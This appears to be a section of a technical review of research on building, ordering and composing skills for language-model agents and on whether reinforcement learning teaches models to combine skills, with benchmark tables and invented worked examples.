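*SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reorganises a library of skills stored as written instructions. A language model looks for related skills. If they share a step, it moves that step into a smaller skill and rewrites the originals to refer to it. If they follow the same general plan, it writes a more abstract skill that describes the plan. For example, read_invoice and read_receipt could share a skill for finding the total, and both could fall under a general skill for reading financial documents. The paper calls the smaller skills "atomic", but they are learned procedures, not atomic actions.

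For a new task, the agent retrieves related skills and recombines them. It takes an outline from the abstract skills and fills in the details from the smaller ones. If the task succeeds, the agent refines the new skill and adds it to the library.

Xiong and colleagues tested SkillPyramid with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B in ALFWorld, in a simulated shop and in a text game about science experiments. SkillPyramid's average score was 73.7, compared with 65.8 for the same starting skills in a flat library and 53.4 without skills. They attribute the gain over the flat library to how SkillPyramid organises skills. But SkillPyramid also adds skills during the test and the flat library does not, so the added skills may explain some of the gain.

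A test with DeepSeek-V3.2 helps separate the two explanations. On ALFWorld, the full system scored 81.4, the same system scored 76.4 when it couldn't keep its new skills, and the flat library scored 75.7. The last two differ by about one task out of 140, so organisation alone made almost no difference there. It may have helped more on the science game, where the scores were 76.3, 73.7 and 71.6, in the same order.

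Recombining parts of old skills worked better than writing new ones from scratch. With skills written from scratch, the agent scored 64.3 on ALFWorld, slightly below the 66.4 it scored with no skills.

When Xiong and colleagues manually checked a small sample of the reorganised library, they still found errors in 2 of 20 extracted steps, 4 of 20 abstract skills and 4 of 30 newly added skills. They counted a skill as wrong if its sources didn't support it, it generalised too far, or it was at the wrong level of the hierarchy. Each newly added skill had come from a successful task, so success did not rule out these errors. In the simulated shop, abstraction sometimes removed an unusual detail from a request, and the agent then searched for a similar but unsuitable product.

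*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of Qwen3.5-4B to create a skill from a recorded run, merge two similar skills into a broader one, or improve a skill after using it on a task. A merged skill replaces the originals instead of calling them, so merging makes the library more general but doesn't add layers of skills that call other skills.

To collect training examples, the researchers had the untrained model propose edits and kept those that raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points. For a merge, they averaged the change across the two tasks that the original skills came from, so an example could pass even if the merged skill did worse on one of them. If a merged skill raises success on one task from 0 of 5 attempts to 5 of 5 and lowers it on the other from 5 of 5 to 4 of 5, the average gain is 40 points, which is enough to pass. Once trained,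 the model merges skills without checking whether the result works better.

Zhang and colleagues tested different combinations of edits for building a library in advance, and again used Qwen3.5-4B to carry out the tasks. The scores are for τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Edits used to build the library | τ²-Bench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
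| Create | 73.8 | 58.5 |
| Create and improve | 75.6 | 57.3 |
| Create and merge | 77.5 | 59.0 |
| Create, merge and improve | 76.9 | 57.9 |

Merging helped on both benchmarks, though only slightly on LiveCodeBench. Improving a skill made the programming results worse, perhaps because it fitted the skill too closely to one problem.

The main results show larger gains but provide less evidence about reuse. SkillComposer raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on τ²-Bench from 79.5 to 85.7 when it started from a stored library and then refined a skill over repeated attempts at the same task. Zhang and colleagues report the score from the best round, which also favours the method. With only the stored library, the model scored 81.0 on τ²-Bench and 54.7 on LiveCodeBench, below its LiveCodeBench score of 56.6 without any skills. These library scores differ from those in the table above, so it is safer to compare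 scores within each experiment than between experiments.

### Planning the next skill

In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes skills before the agent has succeeded at them, whereas the methods described so far build on what an agent has already done. The agent plays Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The language model reads the game's manual and lists possible skills, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it should produce. Making an iron pickaxe, for instance, requires a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, coal and iron.

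A proposed skill qualifies only if existing skills can bring about its starting conditions but can't already achieve its result. An earlier version of *SCALAR* describes a skill library in terms of the furthest states an agent can reach by combining its skills. Each new skill starts from one of these states and leads somewhere the agent couldn't reach before.

A planning program then finds a sequence of existing skills that leads to the starting conditions. From there, a neural network learns the new skill by reinforcement learning, using a reward that the language model wrote as code. Each skill in this library is a trained policy that chooses individual game actions, so its depth is 1. The new skill still depends on the earlier ones, because the agent needs them to reach the starting conditions.

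In SCALAR, training a new skill also changes the older ones, whereas a Python function stays the same when another function starts calling it. The agent might collect iron but finish with low health next to a monster, which would ruin whatever it tried next. SCALAR passes rewards from later skills back to earlier ones, so the agent learns to collect iron without ending up in that position.

The language model's initial descriptions can be badly wrong. It estimated that the agent would need 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron to collect a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. SCALAR therefore gives the model records of the first successful attempts and prompts it to correct the requirements. With these corrections, the agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 67.3% without them.

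The best conventional reinforcement-learning method reached 46.9%. Part of that gap comes from different training goals, since the conventional methods earned rewards for every achievement in the game while SCALAR focused on the skills needed for a diamond. In a harder version of the game, SCALAR reached the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of attempts, and none of the conventional methods got there.

This focus also made SCALAR less likely to enter the dungeon, an earlier stage on the way to the mines. It did so in only 58.4% of attempts, compared with 77.4% to 96.5% for the other methods. Fighting zombies was not a listed requirement for entering the dungeon, so SCALAR didn't practise it. Agents trained with the other methods had learned to fight while pursuing other rewards, and this helped them survive.

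Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after training. When a crafting table required three pieces of wood instead of two, SCALAR's success at collecting diamonds fell from 88.1% to 0.7%, because the agent needs a table early in the sequence. The language model then used new records of play to correct the requirement, and success recovered to 86.7%.

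## How does an agent choose and order stored skills for a task?

An agent can also combine skills for a single task without storing the combination. It picks skills from its library, puts them in order and follows the resulting plan. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a joint decision about which skills to use, how many, and in what order. These choices affect one another because adding one skill may require running another first.

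A common starting point is to retrieve the skills whose descriptions are most similar to the request, much as Voyager does. Suppose someone asks the accounts agent to "pay the Halden Paper invoice", and the search gives these invented scores:

| Skill | Description | Similarity | Needed in the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay_invoice | Pay an invoice, given its order number | 0.8 | Yes, second |
| remind_customer | Remind a customer to pay an invoice | 0.7 | No |
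| read_invoice | Read the supplier, date, amount and currency | 0.6 | No, match_invoice calls it |
| match_invoice | Find the purchase order for a document | 0.4 | Yes, first |

If the agent retrieves only the top three skills, it misses match_invoice, and pay_invoice can't start without an order number. If it retrieves all four, it has to ignore remind_customer and work out that match_invoice, the last on the list, should run first. Prerequisites are easy to miss because people often don't mention them in their requests.

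If pay_invoice called match_invoice itself, the agent would not need to retrieve match_invoice separately. Nesting skills this way sets part of their order when the agent writes them, so the agent has less to decide during the task.

Short descriptions make the search harder. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from about 80,000 skills, many of them overlapping. Accuracy was 37 to 44 percentage points lower when the search could not use the full text of each skill. This is a problem for the Agent Skills format, because agents see only names and descriptions at startup.

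### Splitting the request into steps

*Compositional Skill Routing for LLM Agents* (2026) presents a system that breaks up the request before searching. It is also called SkillWeaver, but it is not the 2025 web agent. It works in three stages:

1. Decompose. A language model splits the request into sub-tasks that should each need one skill.
2. Retrieve. A search program finds several candidate skills for each sub-task.
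3. Compose. A planner chooses candidates that work together and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows with no loops. Each arrow leads from a skill to another that depends on it.

The model may split the request into steps that don't match the stored skills. For the Halden invoice, it might list opening the file, finding the supplier, finding the total, looking up the order and paying. The system therefore uses this first list to retrieve possibly relevant skills, shows them to the model as hints, and has it split the request again. After seeing match_invoice, the model can reduce the five steps to two.

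The test set has 300 requests and 2,209 skills from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. These skills are tool specifications, so many of them would count as tools rather than learned skills under Li's distinction. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, the hints raised decomposition accuracy from 51.0% to 67.7%. But a plan counts as accurate if it has the same number of steps as the reference answer, even if the steps themselves are wrong.

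The hints also helped when the pool contained no skills from the categories that the task needed. They couldn't have pointed to the right skills then, so they probably gave the model a better idea of how much work one skill usually does. TechTalks' *Beyond ReAct* (2026), which includes comments from the paper's author, Xueping Gao, reports that without hints, a 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model split tasks too finely, and hints improved its accuracy too.

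Retrieval remained weak. Of 24 categories, the top result came from the right one for only 34% of steps, or 41% when the number of steps was correct. These figures measure only whether the category was right, so the skill itself could still be wrong.

According to TechTalks, a large model with every tool name in its prompt split requests into steps almost perfectly but found the right category only 21.1% of the time. A ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and taking one action, had a decomposition accuracy of 0%. This measure compares only step counts, so a score of 0% doesn't mean the agent failed every task.

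The system used about 1,160 tokens of skill descriptions per request, compared with an estimated 884,000 for the whole library. Gao points out that this saving applies to the tools shown during execution, not to all the computation. The 884,000 figure assumes about 400 tokens per skill. At the 100 that the Agent Skills format loads at startup, the library would take about 221,000 tokens.

### Predicting the whole sequence

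Zhao and colleagues train a small network to write the plan directly, as a sequence of skill identifiers that ends with a stop symbol. They call it SkillComposer, the same name as the system for merging skills described earlier. Each choice depends on the task and the skills already chosen:

P(plan | task) = P(first skill | task) × P(second skill | task, first skill) × … × P(stop | task, all chosen skills)

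At each step, the network scores every skill i in the library:

score(i) = context(i) + 1.0 × relevance(i) + 0.5 × membership(i)

The context score takes account of the plan so far. Relevance measures how many words the task and the skill's description share, with more weight for rare words. Membership estimates whether the skill belongs anywhere in the plan. With invented context and membership scores, the first step for the Halden invoice might look like this:

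| Skill | Context | Relevance | Membership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match_invoice | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.85 |
| pay_invoice | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| remind_customer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The network can put match_invoice first even though that skill's description is the least similar to the request. The network has to learn this order from examples. Zhao and colleagues assembled 9,872 examples for a library of 196 skills. Of these examples, 65 are real tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of long tasks with human-written skills, and Gemini models wrote the rest. For tasks that combine skills, the order came from a graph that links two skills if one's output fits the other's input or if agents had used them together.

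Zhao and colleagues trained the network only on the synthetic examples and tested it on the 65 real ones. The F1 score in the table balances the share of chosen skills that were correct against the share of correct skills that the method chose.

| Method | F1 | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 43.6 | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing from all 196 skills | 59.9 | 15.4% |
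| Word matching, always two skills | 60.6 | 10.8% |
| SkillComposer | 62.9 | 20.0% |
| Word matching, given the correct number of skills | 74.2 | 47.7% |

The last row suggests that much of the difficulty lies in deciding how many skills to use. When given that number, simple word matching did better than SkillComposer. The experiment provides little evidence about order, because none of the five measures of plan quality checks whether a prerequisite comes before the skill that needs it.

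### Planning for failures

A plan that records why one skill comes before another is easier to repair when a step fails. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, turn retrieved skills into a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of arrow:

- A data arrow means that one skill's output is another's input, as when match_invoice supplies the order number for pay_invoice.
- A state arrow means that one skill creates a condition that another needs, such as being logged in to the bank.
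- An order arrow records a preference that the system can change, such as archiving an invoice after paying it.

A language model proposes the skill calls. The system checks their inputs, adds arrows between skills by matching each skill's effects with the starting conditions of others, and drops any skill it can't connect. That last step could remove remind_customer from the payment plan.

The system checks each skill's starting conditions before running it and checks the result afterwards. After a failure, it can change the skill's inputs, insert a missing prerequisite, substitute another skill, rearrange the arrows between skills, or skip the step if its result is already in place. For example, if pay_invoice has no order number, the system can insert match_invoice before it. If these repairs fail, the system makes a new plan or falls back on ReAct.

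If each skill has d dependants in the plan and a repair reaches h arrows away, the repair covers roughly d^h skills. With d = 2 and h = 2, that is four skills, whether the plan contains ten or fifty. Replanning everything after the failure could involve nearly the whole plan. But the formula only limits how far the repair reaches, and the damage may have spread further. For example, a wrong order number might pass the check on match_invoice and cause errors many steps later.

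Xia and colleagues tested GraSP with eight models on ALFWorld and on benchmarks for science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and Bash commands (InterCode). The baselines were ReAct with and without skills and two methods that learn from past attempts, Reflexion and ExpeL. GraSP scored highest in every comparison, beating the best baseline by an average of 6.9 points. Its lead was much smaller on Bash commands, where it beat ReAct with the same skills by less than one point for six of the eight models.

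The table shows what happened when Xia and colleagues added GraSP's parts one at a time, using DeepSeek V3.2.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| All skills, with no selection | 67.1 | 71.0 |
| Retrieved skills, with no graph | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| Plus memory of past runs | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| Plus the graph | 78.4 | 82.7 |
| Plus local repair | 79.7 | 84.1 |
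| Plus the choice of falling back on ReAct | 80.6 | 84.9 |

In Xia and colleagues' results, selecting a smaller set of skills made the biggest difference, adding 7.8 points on ALFWorld and 8.6 on ScienceWorld. The graph added 1.9 and 1.6 points. Removing the graph from the full system lowered the scores by 3.8 and 3.4 points, perhaps because local repair works less well without it. Xia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that organising skills now matters more than having more of them.

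### Learning which skills come first

GraSP builds a new graph for each task, whereas *SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a graph of the whole library and updates it during training. Its skills are short pieces of written advice. One kind of link means that a skill must come before another, a second that a general skill makes a specific one more effective, and a third that two skills often appear together in successful runs.

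For a new task, SkillGraph starts with its general skills and those for that type of task. It adds their prerequisites, going back up to two links, and some skills that depend on them, then sorts the result so that prerequisites come first. In the accounts office, it could get from pay_invoice to match_invoice whether or not their descriptions resemble the request.

Each link has a weight between 0 and 1. When a run succeeds, SkillGraph adds 0.05 to the weight of every link it followed. At each checkpoint, it multiplies all weights by 0.99 and deletes links that fall below 0.05. Unused links disappear slowly, and one that starts at 0.3 lasts for 179 checkpoints.

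Successful runs can also create new links, but these only record that two skills appeared together. SkillGraph creates prerequisite links when it first builds the graph and when it splits a broad skill into smaller ones. Training can strengthen these links. It makes sense not to infer prerequisites from skills succeeding together, because an agent might check the calendar before every payment even if the payment doesn't depend on it. To test for a real prerequisite, the system would have to skip the calendar check and see whether the payment still worked, but SkillGraph's update rules include no such test.

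With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SkillGraph completed 93.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 84.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 89.9% and 72.7% for SkillRL. Without graph-based retrieval, SkillGraph's ALFWorld score fell to 59.4%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that prerequisite order is critical. But SkillRL did nearly as well on ALFWorld without a graph, so ordering alone is unlikely to explain the 33.7-point drop. The rest of SkillGraph may work badly with the replacement retrieval method.

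*SkillTrace* (2026) splits a request into smaller queries, as earlier work did, and finds a starting skill for them. It then follows dependencies in a graph to add the missing skills. It completed 53.2% of tasks on SkillsBench and 91.4% on ALFWorld.

### Running skills in separate contexts

An agent that loads a skill's instructions into its main context also keeps the intermediate results there, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows. The agent can instead give the skill's instructions and the input to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context, which returns only its final answer. For example, a subagent running match_invoice could receive a file path and return an order number without adding the invoice's text to the main context.

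Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Subagents vs Agent Skills* that subagents need a clear skill contract. A skill contract states what a skill requires, what it returns and how its result is checked. Their contracts cover the inputs and outputs, which they compare to the start and stopping conditions of an option.

One experiment used 64 SkillsBench tasks and two sets of skills. Few of the human-written skills specified their inputs and outputs, and for every model, running these skills in the main context worked as well as or better than running them in subagents. Subagents did better with the second set, which was newly written with contracts specifying inputs and outputs, especially for smaller models. These new skills came from GPT-5.3 Codex's successful runs on the same tasks, so the experiment compares ways of running skills but doesn't test reuse on new tasks.

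Subagents also lost less accuracy when the researchers filled the context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. They used more tokens in total because the main agent had to repeat information to them. But for GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, the longest single context was shorter with subagents on over 80% of tasks.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to test ways of presenting the skill library. The agent either saw all the skills at once or navigated headings arranged as a tree or as a graph, where a skill could appear under several headings. The researchers also tried a simple two-level arrangement that grouped skills by the task they came from. The graph and the two-level arrangement did best. In every arrangement, the agent did best when it opened headings in its main context and ran the skills as subagents.

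Each test task already had a heading containing the skills learned from it, which gave the two-level arrangement an advantage it wouldn't have on a new task. The headings don't create nested skills. If read_invoice is under "Finance" and then "Invoices", its nesting depth is still 1, because the headings contain no procedures. And match_invoice can call read_invoice even if the agent sees the whole library as one list.

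### What happens as the library grows

A larger library is more likely to contain a useful skill, but also more likely to contain others that resemble it. In the payment example, remind_customer makes selection harder than a hundred weather-forecasting skills would. *SkillFusion* (2026) reviews earlier work that found selection accuracy dropped sharply once a library passed a critical size. It also cites a study in which agents using simple retrieval from 34,000 unedited skills lost most of the benefit of having them.

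Better retrieval can delay the problem. *SkillDAG* (2026), which also links skills in a graph, reports that its ranking held up when the pool of skills grew tenfold, while an earlier graph method's ranking got worse. In the GraSP experiments, an agent without a graph did best when it retrieved about three skills and roughly 6% worse when it retrieved eight. GraSP with eight skills still scored 79.4, compared with the other agent's best score of 74.9.

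An agent can find the right skills and still fail the task. *CompSkill* (2026) describes it as a common finding that even a relevant skill can make performance worse. Zhao and colleagues ran two coding agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks, both with and without the correct skills supplied, which helps separate selection from execution. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| Skills supplied | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
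|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| Three most similar | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| SkillComposer's plan | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The correct skills | 51.1% | 48.4% |

With Codex, SkillComposer succeeded in three more of 225 attempts than simple retrieval did, and with Gemini, five more. Its full training set includes 65 SkillsBench tasks, so the comparison is fair only if it used the version of SkillComposer trained without them.

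Codex scored 21.8 points lower with all 196 skills, which include the correct ones, than with the correct skills alone. It would gain only another 7.1 points if the correct skills replaced the three most similar ones. Even with the correct skills, Codex failed 48.9% of attempts and Gemini failed 51.6%, and better selection can't prevent those failures. Some may come from mistakes in carrying out the instructions, and others from gaps in the skills or the 20-minute time limit.

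## Can a model learn to combine skills held in its weights?

A model can hold read_invoice and match_invoice in its weights instead of as code in a library, for instance after training on thousands of invoices and orders. As with an adapter, people then can't inspect read_invoice or call it on its own. They can still ask the model to read an invoice, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model follows the same steps when it reads and matches an invoice in one go.

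Nobody can combine two skills in a model's weights by writing a few lines of code, so training has to produce the combination. SAGE also used reinforcement learning, but its model learned to write functions and call them from an external library. Without a library, the model has to carry out both skills itself and pass the result of one to the other.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new problems by combining familiar skills in ways that training did not include. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) distinguishes it from length generalisation, the ability to solve larger problems than those in training. Suppose a model has practised reading invoices and converting the amounts, and reading receipts and matching them to orders. Reading an invoice and matching it to an order would test compositional generalisation, because the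 combination is new but the length is the same. Processing fifty invoices after practising on five would test length generalisation. Many experiments change both the combination and the length, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

### Invented functions

It is hard to tell whether a model has learned to combine two skills or saw the combination during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by writing 25 functions that transform strings of letters and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. Take two of these functions. One, f, removes any letter that repeats the letter just before it. The other, g, adds the reversed string to the end. For x = "see", the model has to work out:

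```
g("see")     -> "seeees"
f("seeees")  -> "ses"
```

So f(g("see")) is "ses". A model that knows both functions perfectly can still get this wrong:

| What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Applies g, then f | ses (correct) |
| Applies f, then g | sees |
| Applies only f | se |
| Applies only g | seeees |

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. They showed it each function's code and collected its correct worked answers, then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts and answers. After that, the model had to predict a function's output from its name alone.

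The second stage split the functions into two groups. The model trained on problems from one group and was tested on combinations from the other, so it knew every function in the test but had not practised combining them. The reinforcement-learning runs gave a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 otherwise. For comparison, another run fine-tuned the model repeatedly on its own correct answers to the paired problems.

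| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model needed both the paired problems and reinforcement learning. The result for two functions is clearer evidence of compositional generalisation than the result for three, because the two-function test problems are as long as the training problems, while three functions also make the chain longer. The model trained on pairs still solved about 15% of problems with four functions.

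Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the answers to the three-function problems. In the other versions of the model, more than half of the answers ignored the combination altogether, and more than 35% misread its structure. The version trained on pairs no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

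On problems with five functions, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024. This is good evidence against the simple version of an argument some researchers make, that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new and only makes a model give its best existing answers more often. If that were true, the original model should catch up when it gets many attempts, as it largely did on problems with two functions. The original model might still have solved more of the five-function problems with far more attempts.

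Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability carries over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. None of these models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Practice at combining skills therefore helped on another task, but only when the model already had the skills that task required.

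### When reinforcement learning adds nothing

Ni, Tan and colleagues got the opposite result on a similar task in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025). They trained small models, with about 45 million parameters each, from scratch on two operations. One replaces every character in a string according to a fixed table, and the other moves the first character to the end. The pretraining data included examples of each operation applied twice in a row, but never one followed by the other.

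The model scored 0% on the mixed sequences, and reinforcement learning with GRPO didn't help, even when the training problems were mixed sequences. When mixed sequences made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the model scored 75% before reinforcement learning. GRPO then raised the score by up to 10 points.

Ni and colleagues explain the failure with a theorem. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability Q, then the ideal result of training with this penalty is a success probability of

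aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β).

If Q is zero, the result is zero no matter how large a is. The table shows the result for an invented value, a = 100, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

| Success before training (Q) | Ideal success after training | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.0008% |
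| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is probably closer to what went wrong. Ni and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.005, which puts a at about 10⁸⁷. At that value, the formula would allow near-certain success from almost any Q above zero. But GRPO compared only eight attempts per problem in this experiment. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately. In a real network, learning to answer one prompt changes the answers to others, which is how Yuan's model could get better at combinations it had never been trained on.

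#### Why the two results differ

| | Yuan and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45 million parameters, trained from scratch |
| Pretraining | Broad text and code | Only the two operations, never mixed |
| Success before reinforcement learning | About 5% with three functions | 0% on mixed sequences |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | 50,000, with 16 attempts at each | 1,000, with 8 attempts at each |
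| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | None | 0.005 |

Pretraining most likely explains the conflict. Llama was pretrained on a lot of code, in which one function often calls another, so it had probably learned something about what f(g(x)) means before it learned what f and g do. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen its occasional successes, whereas Ni's model had no successes to start from. The choice of single or mixed problems for reinforcement learning can't explain the conflict, because Ni and colleagues tried both. But the two experiments also differ in model size and amount of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

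*Select and Improve* (2026) tests the role of earlier data more closely, using a model that learned to solve single algebra problems and then had reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. The reinforcement learning helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the separate parts. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result, since Yuan's model had no worked examples of combinations before reinforcement learning. Chain length may matter, because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which a model is more likely to solve by luck than a chain of three to five.

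### Practising the parts or the whole

Both sides agree that practising single skills is not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) had already reported that, in mathematics, models did well on separate skills after reinforcement learning but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the training data contained no combined problems.

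He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the difference more systematically, using operations on data structures such as lists and trees. A single-skill problem might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero. A combined problem requires several operations in a row:

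```
start                     [1, 2, 3]
insert 4 at position 2    [1, 2, 4, 3]
delete position 0         [2, 4, 3]
insert 5 at position 1    [2, 5, 4, 3]
```

They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on combined problems, for the same number of steps. The version trained on single operations improved on those but did not reliably improve on combined problems. The version trained on combined problems improved on them and was usually about as good as the first version at single operations. They found the same pattern with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the problems mixed insertions with deletions.

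The gap depended on how the operations were combined. Training on single operations helped a little when a problem repeated one operation, but hardly at all when insertions alternated with deletions. The gap was largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. On those problems, all versions were close to perfect at the separate operations, but the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer. The version trained on combined problems did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

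Each combined problem contains several operations, so training on combined problems gives more practice in the same number of steps. That extra practice might explain part of the advantage on the simpler problems, but it can't easily explain the result for branches, where the models had already mastered the separate operations.

He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions generated by a program. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the sizes used in training but much worse on larger ones, while the performance of the model trained with reinforcement learning dropped less. This agrees with Yuan's comparison, although Yuan's fine-tuned model also did badly on new problems of the same size.

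#### Linking existing problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made combined training problems by having a language model link existing maths problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. In one example, the answer to the first problem is 7, which the new problem calls X. They replace the number 1 in the second problem with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model being trained then has to find X before it can work out Y and solve the second problem.

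Xu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models either on ordinary problems or on linked pairs, then tested them on chains of three. They call the number of linked problems the "depth", which differs from the nesting depth of a stored skill. They averaged the scores over eight attempts.

| Model | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on linked pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 |
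| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
| 30B-A3B | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 |

The 30B model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size is not directly comparable with the others. Among the other three models, the gain shrinks as size increases, mainly because larger models already do better after ordinary training. When Xu and colleagues say that the benefits of their method grow with model size, they are referring to its effect on standard benchmarks.

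Even without linked pairs, these models solved 40% to 70% of the chains, whereas Yuan's model solved almost no three-function problems after practising single functions. Ordinary maths problems often have several steps, so the models in this experiment had probably already practised combining steps to some extent.

Putting two problems in one prompt helped only when the problems were linked. When Xu and colleagues trained the 4B model on unlinked pairs, it averaged 24.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after ordinary training and 30.3% after training on the same number of linked pairs. A linked pair also tests the intermediate step indirectly, although the reward depends only on the final answer. In the attempts they analysed, the model reached the right final answer with the wrong X only 0.43% of the time.

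### Which combinations come first

Two combinations can use the same number of skills and still differ in difficulty. Park and colleagues used Countdown to study why. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers and drew each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the top. These invented solutions all make 24 and end with a division:

| Shape of the tree | Example | Precision, 1.5B model | Precision, 7B model |
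|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (50 − 2) ÷ (1 + 1) | 88% | 91% |
| Complex part on the left | (7 × 7 − 1) ÷ 2 | 77% | 83% |
| Complex part on the right | 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) | 61% | 80% |

Precision here means how often the model's answers with that shape were correct. The models mastered balanced trees first. The other two shapes have one more layer, and the third is usually the hardest. Park and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from writing the answer from left to right. In the third example, the model has to write "6 ÷" before the expression that makes the division work.

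The order may also depend on the training method, since Park and colleagues found a different order with supervised fine-tuning. It varies with model size too. When subtraction was the last operation, the 7B model did slightly better with the complex part on the right (86%) than on the left (84%).

One experiment tested compositional generalisation separately from length by removing every puzzle of the form A ÷ B + C from training, along with all the four-number patterns built from it. The 1.5B model still learned to produce these patterns, starting with the three-number version. Before training, it could already write expressions of this form but rarely used them for the right puzzles. Training therefore taught the model when to use these patterns, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs an existing ability to build on.

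The models also did better on larger puzzles after training. The 1.5B model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. Learning to solve them reliably took much longer.

### Moving the combination into the harness

A harness can do some of the combining instead. Suppose a model can apply f and g separately but can't work out f(g(x)). A short program could call the model twice:

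```
y = ask_model("Apply g to see")     -> "seeees"
z = ask_model("Apply f to " + y)    -> "ses"
```

Each call is now a problem the model already knows how to solve, even if the whole task is new. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes the input to each call as "locally in-distribution". A person can also check the value of y, but the model still has to learn to write the program.

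Zhang and colleagues' main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that keeps a long document outside the main model's context. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with three alternatives: the model alone, a coding harness called Pi that can use subagents, and CodeAct, which lets the model write code but not call other models from it. All four used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507.

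They trained each setup with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions of those tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The model alone often scored higher than the harnesses on the short tasks, but its scores on the long ones lagged behind. The RLM learned more slowly, but its scores on the long tasks stayed close to its training scores.

CodeAct also did well when ordinary code could solve the task, such as following links in a graph. It struggled when the task required judging the meaning of every piece of text, such as sorting thousands of questions by topic. Pi sometimes learned methods that worked only on short inputs, such as writing out a long list by hand. On the question-sorting task, the RLM's separate calls were about as accurate in the long tests as in training, which supports the explanation that each call remained familiar.

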